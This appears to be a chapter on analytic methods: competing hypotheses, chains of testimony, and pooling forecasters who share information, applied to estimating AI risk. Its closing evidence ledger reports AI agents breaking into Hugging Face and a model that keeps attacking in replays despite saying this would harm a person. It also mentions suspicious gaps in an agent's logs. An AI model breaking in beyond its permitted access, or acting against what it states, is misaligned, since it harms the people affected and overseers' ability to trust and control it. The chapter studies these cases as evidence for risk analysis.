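Heuer's best-known method is the analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH. He thought analysts usually pick the answer that seems likeliest, look for support and stop, without noticing that the same evidence fits other answers. His *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps:

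1. List every reasonable hypothesis, preferably with people who think differently from one another.
2. List the evidence and arguments, including your own assumptions and anything you would expect to see but don't.
3. Draw a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and delete items that don't help to separate them.
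5. Work down each column and try to disprove that hypothesis. The one with the fewest inconsistent items is probably the most likely.
6. Ask what would happen to the conclusion if the few items that decide it were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not only the favourite.
8. Say which future observations would show that events are taking a different course.

In the third step, analysts look for diagnosticity, meaning how well an item of evidence separates the hypotheses. In Heuer's example, a doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but can infer little about which illness it is. Heuer also suggests, as an optional refinement, replacing the marks with the probability of seeing each item if the hypothesis is true.

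Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) has no step for handling overlap between rows of evidence. If an analyst enters each of Curveball's reports as a separate row, the hypothesis that Iraq had no biological weapons programme gets almost a hundred marks of inconsistency, all from one man. Heuer does advise going back to original sources, but only in the sixth step, after the matrix has been filled in. When evidence is correlated, it makes more sense to check the sources at the start and give each original source a single row.

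### Does the matrix help?

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested ACH on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization. Half, chosen at random, received a half-day of training in the method and were told to use it. The others could work however they liked.

Everyone had the same puzzle. A captured man belongs to one of four fictional tribes, which make up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the region's population. The analysts knew twelve things about him, such as the language he speaks, and how common each is in each tribe. With the clues treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives these answers:

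| Tribe | Share of population | Probability after the clues |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH (36%) chose Conda, as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer (33%). Guessing would have produced 25%. With so few people, the true effect of ACH could be anywhere from about 24 percentage points worse to 29 better, so the experiment rules out a very large benefit but not a modest one.

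The table also shows why ACH had trouble here. The clues multiply the probability of Acanda by about 1.6 and that of Conda by about 1.5, so the clues alone barely separate the two tribes. Conda is more probable because it has six times as many people. ACH gives no guidance on starting probabilities, and only 3 of the 25 analysts using it took the population shares into account, compared with 13 of the 25 who didn't use it. This is a serious gap for catastrophe estimates, where people's starting credences differ more than their readings of the evidence.

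ACH did lead more analysts to consider diagnosticity, with 20 of the 25 doing so compared with 8 in the other group. But only five followed the rule of counting just the inconsistent evidence, and nine reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. Dhami and colleagues think the method would suit real problems even less, because their evidence is ambiguous and unreliable. The puzzle contained no overlapping sources, so the results don't show whether ACH helps with those.

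Other tests have been equally discouraging. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) found in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* that ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, only among people with no professional experience of analysis. In a later British experiment, which used a scenario adapted from the Iraqi weapons case, the version of ACH that the government teaches its analysts made no statistically significant difference to confirmation bias or to the effect of the order in which evidence arrived.

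Counting papers would overstate even this small body of research, because the four papers cover only two experiments. The 2004 experiment, which had 24 participants, appeared again in a journal in 2008. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, which also found that ACH failed to improve accuracy, used the same 50 British analysts and the same tribes.

### Chains of testimony

The statistician David Schum approached overlapping evidence through the law. A witness may testify that the defendant was at the scene when the defendant was not. In *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, Schum and Martin therefore separate two inferences. The first is from the testimony to the defendant's presence, which depends on the witness's credibility, and the second is from the defendant's presence to guilt.

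They also distinguish corroborative redundancy, where two witnesses report the same event, from cumulative redundancy, where witnesses report different events, one of which makes the other nearly certain. For example, if we believe a witness who saw the defendant at the scene, finding the defendant's coat there adds little.

An AI example shows how to calculate the effect. Let H be the claim that AI will do most AI research by the end of 2028, and let D be the event that AI has already doubled the pace of research at some company. Suppose D has probability 80% if H is true and 20% if it is false. An evaluator reports a doubling with probability 90% if D happened and 20% if it didn't. If the evaluator's accuracy doesn't depend on H, the likelihood ratio of the report for H is

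(0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.76 / 0.34 = 2.2

Knowing D for certain would give a ratio of 4, so the evaluator's fallibility reduces the ratio by almost half, to 2.2. If a second, equally reliable evaluator examines the company separately and also reports a doubling, multiplying 2.2 by itself gives about 5, which is more than the ratio for D itself. The correct calculation includes both reports in the step from testimony to event and gives a ratio of 3.4 for the pair, so the second report contributes a factor of only 1.5. The total can't exceed 4, however many evaluators agree.

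Pieces of evidence can also be stronger together than separately. Schum (2013) uses likelihood ratios to study both this synergy and redundancy. An unexplained gap in an AI agent's logs may mean little on its own, as may an unexplained network connection, but a gap that covers exactly the minutes of the connection is significant.

Schum and Martin also tested how people handle such evidence. Participants who had to weigh a large body of evidence in their heads double-counted redundant testimony and sometimes treated contradictory testimony as corroboration. These errors disappeared when the same people judged the small steps in the reasoning. The results are more encouraging than those from tests of ACH, and the difference is probably due to what people had to write down. In an ACH matrix, people mark whether an item is "consistent" with a hypothesis, which is vague, while Schum and Martin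 asked about each link in the reasoning separately.

### Pooling forecasters who share information

Forecasters who have read the same reports are like witnesses who have talked to one another. Suppose five forecasters each start at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) on a claim. They all read the same public report, which has a likelihood ratio of 3, and each also has a private piece of evidence with a ratio of 2. Each forecaster ends at odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

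The average of their forecasts is 60%, but someone who had all six pieces of evidence would have odds of 24 to 1, or 96%. Averaging gives the shared report its full weight but each private item only a fifth of its weight. Multiplying the five forecasts together as if they were independent gives 99.9%, which is too high because it counts the report five times.

Averaging also keeps any error in the shared evidence. Random errors in the private items largely cancel, but an error in the public report shifts all five forecasts in the same direction, and adding more forecasters who have read the report won't correct it.

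Forecasting researchers partly correct for the neglected private evidence by extremizing, which means pushing the average towards 0 or 1. For forecasts of world events, the statistician Ville Satopää and colleagues average the logarithms of the odds and multiply the result by a number greater than 1. In the example above, the right multiplier is about 7.8. If all the forecasters had read only the same things, the multiplier would be 1 and the simple average would be correct. So extremizing helps when forecasters know different things, but it makes the average less accurate when they have mostly read one another.

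Extremizing can also mislead when the event is rare. Suppose two forecasters start at 20%, share no reports, and each have private evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Both reach 27%. Their combined evidence supports 36%, but the usual formula pushes any average below 50% towards zero, so it would lower the 27%. The formula should instead push the average away from the probability the forecasters started with, which for AI catastrophe is the number they disagree about most.

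There is little reason to extremize survey estimates of AI risk. The 59 leaders polled at the Summit on Existential Security, for example, had read many of the same essays and forecasts.

Plain averaging can still help when analysts share the same evidence. In the tribes experiment, every analyst had identical information, so their answers differed only through errors of reasoning. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* reports that the average error fell by 61% after each analyst's probabilities were adjusted to obey the rules of probability, such as adding up to 100%, and then averaged across analysts. Training in ACH, which took half a day, produced no comparable improvement.

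An average can also hide that people agree for incompatible reasons. In 2002 the CIA and the Department of Energy both concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The CIA thought Iraq's aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium, and would not have reached its conclusion without them. The Department of Energy, which had the nuclear experts, thought the tubes were for something else but that Iraq's other activity was enough to support the conclusion. The official wording, "most agencies believe", made this look like agreement. Two people who each put the probability of AI catastrophe at 20%, one because of misuse and the other because of misalignment, may similarly reject each other's reasons.

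### A map of linked questions

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project applied similar ideas to AI. Its 2022 report grew out of a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah that showed how the main disagreements about AI risk depend on one another. The project expanded the diagram into a larger map and built a first version in software that can accept probabilities and pass them from one question to the next.

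A map like this helps with correlated evidence because each underlying question appears once. A finding about how much AI speeds up research is entered under that question and then affects both timelines and takeoff speed, so nobody has to decide separately how far each should move. People can still enter one finding at several points or leave out a common cause. Someone also has to keep the map up to date, and the project published its report before ChatGPT existed.

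### An evidence ledger

A simpler tool is a ledger with one row for each development. It combines Heuer's matrix, the search for original sources and Schum's separate steps. The ledger below covers four events from earlier sections, and all its likelihoods are invented for illustration.

The timeline rows compare two hypotheses, that AI will do most AI research by the end of 2028 ("early") and that it won't ("late"). The alignment rows use the three models from the discussion of the Hugging Face break-in: training makes agents pursue success in ways that safeguards won't contain ("uncontained"), agents cheat but engineers learn to stop it ("fixable"), or AI models imitate decent people and rarely break serious rules ("decent").

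| Development | Original source | Hypotheses it separates | Illustrative likelihoods | Belief it reaches directly | Belief it reaches only through another | Overlap with evidence already counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task horizons double about every three months (January 2026) | METR's tests of AI models | Early / late | 60% / 30% | Timelines | Loss of control, through timelines | None, as the first entry |
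| Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before (November 2026) | Anthropic's internal data, which METR examined | Early / late | 75% / 50% given the row above (60% / 20% alone) | Timelines | Loss of control, through timelines | Large, since both rows reflect the same recent progress |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face (July 2026) | Records of the agents' activity | Uncontained / fixable / decent | 70% / 50% / 5% | Difficulty of alignment | Loss of control, through alignment | Little |
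| Mythos 5 keeps attacking in replays, though it says when asked that this would harm a real person (October 2026) | The UK AI Security Institute's experiments | Uncontained / fixable / decent | 60% / 40% / 5% | Difficulty of alignment | Loss of control, through alignment | Large, since the break-in had already discredited "decent" |

Suppose someone starts with 30% on "early", 20% on "uncontained" and 40% on each of the other two models. The task horizons have a likelihood ratio of 2 for "early", and the Anthropic finding multiplies the odds by a further 1.5, so "early" rises from 30% to 56%. Using the Anthropic finding's standalone ratio of 3 instead would have raised it to 72%.

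The order of entry doesn't affect the result. If the Anthropic finding is entered first, it has its full ratio of 3, and the task horizons then have a ratio of 1. People who disagree about which of the two shortened timelines may do so because they heard about them in a different order.

On alignment, keeping all three models separate in the ledger accounts for the overlap. The break-in raises "uncontained" from 20% to 39% and nearly eliminates "decent". The replays then only weakly distinguish "uncontained" from "fixable", and "uncontained" ends at 51%. Someone who lumped "fixable" and "decent" together as "optimism", and gave each event its standalone ratio against that mixture, would reach 63%. The extra 12 points come from counting the elimination of "decent" twice.

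To estimate the probability of loss of control, this person needs its probability under each combination of beliefs. Suppose it is 30% if AI research is automated early and agents are uncontained, 10% if automation is late and agents are uncontained, 4% if automation is early and agents are contained, and 1% otherwise. If timelines and alignment are independent, the estimate rises from 4.7% to 12.1%. The standalone ratios would have given 16.5%. An optimist could enter smaller ratios in any row and get a lower estimate, and the two could then see which entry they disagreed about.

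Heuer's sixth step tests how much the conclusion depends on particular items. When rows overlap, removing items one at a time understates their importance. Removing the break-in alone lowers the 12.1% to 10.1%, and removing the replays alone lowers it to 9.9%, but removing both lowers it to 6.4%. Similarly, each of Curveball's supposed corroborators made the others look dispensable. It is safer to remove all the items that share a source or an assumption together.

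These two rows share an assumption, since both events happened during hacking tests in which developers had switched off some of the usual safeguards. If agents behave this way only in such tests, both rows lose most of their weight as evidence, and this person's estimate should end up much closer to 6.4% than to 12.1%.
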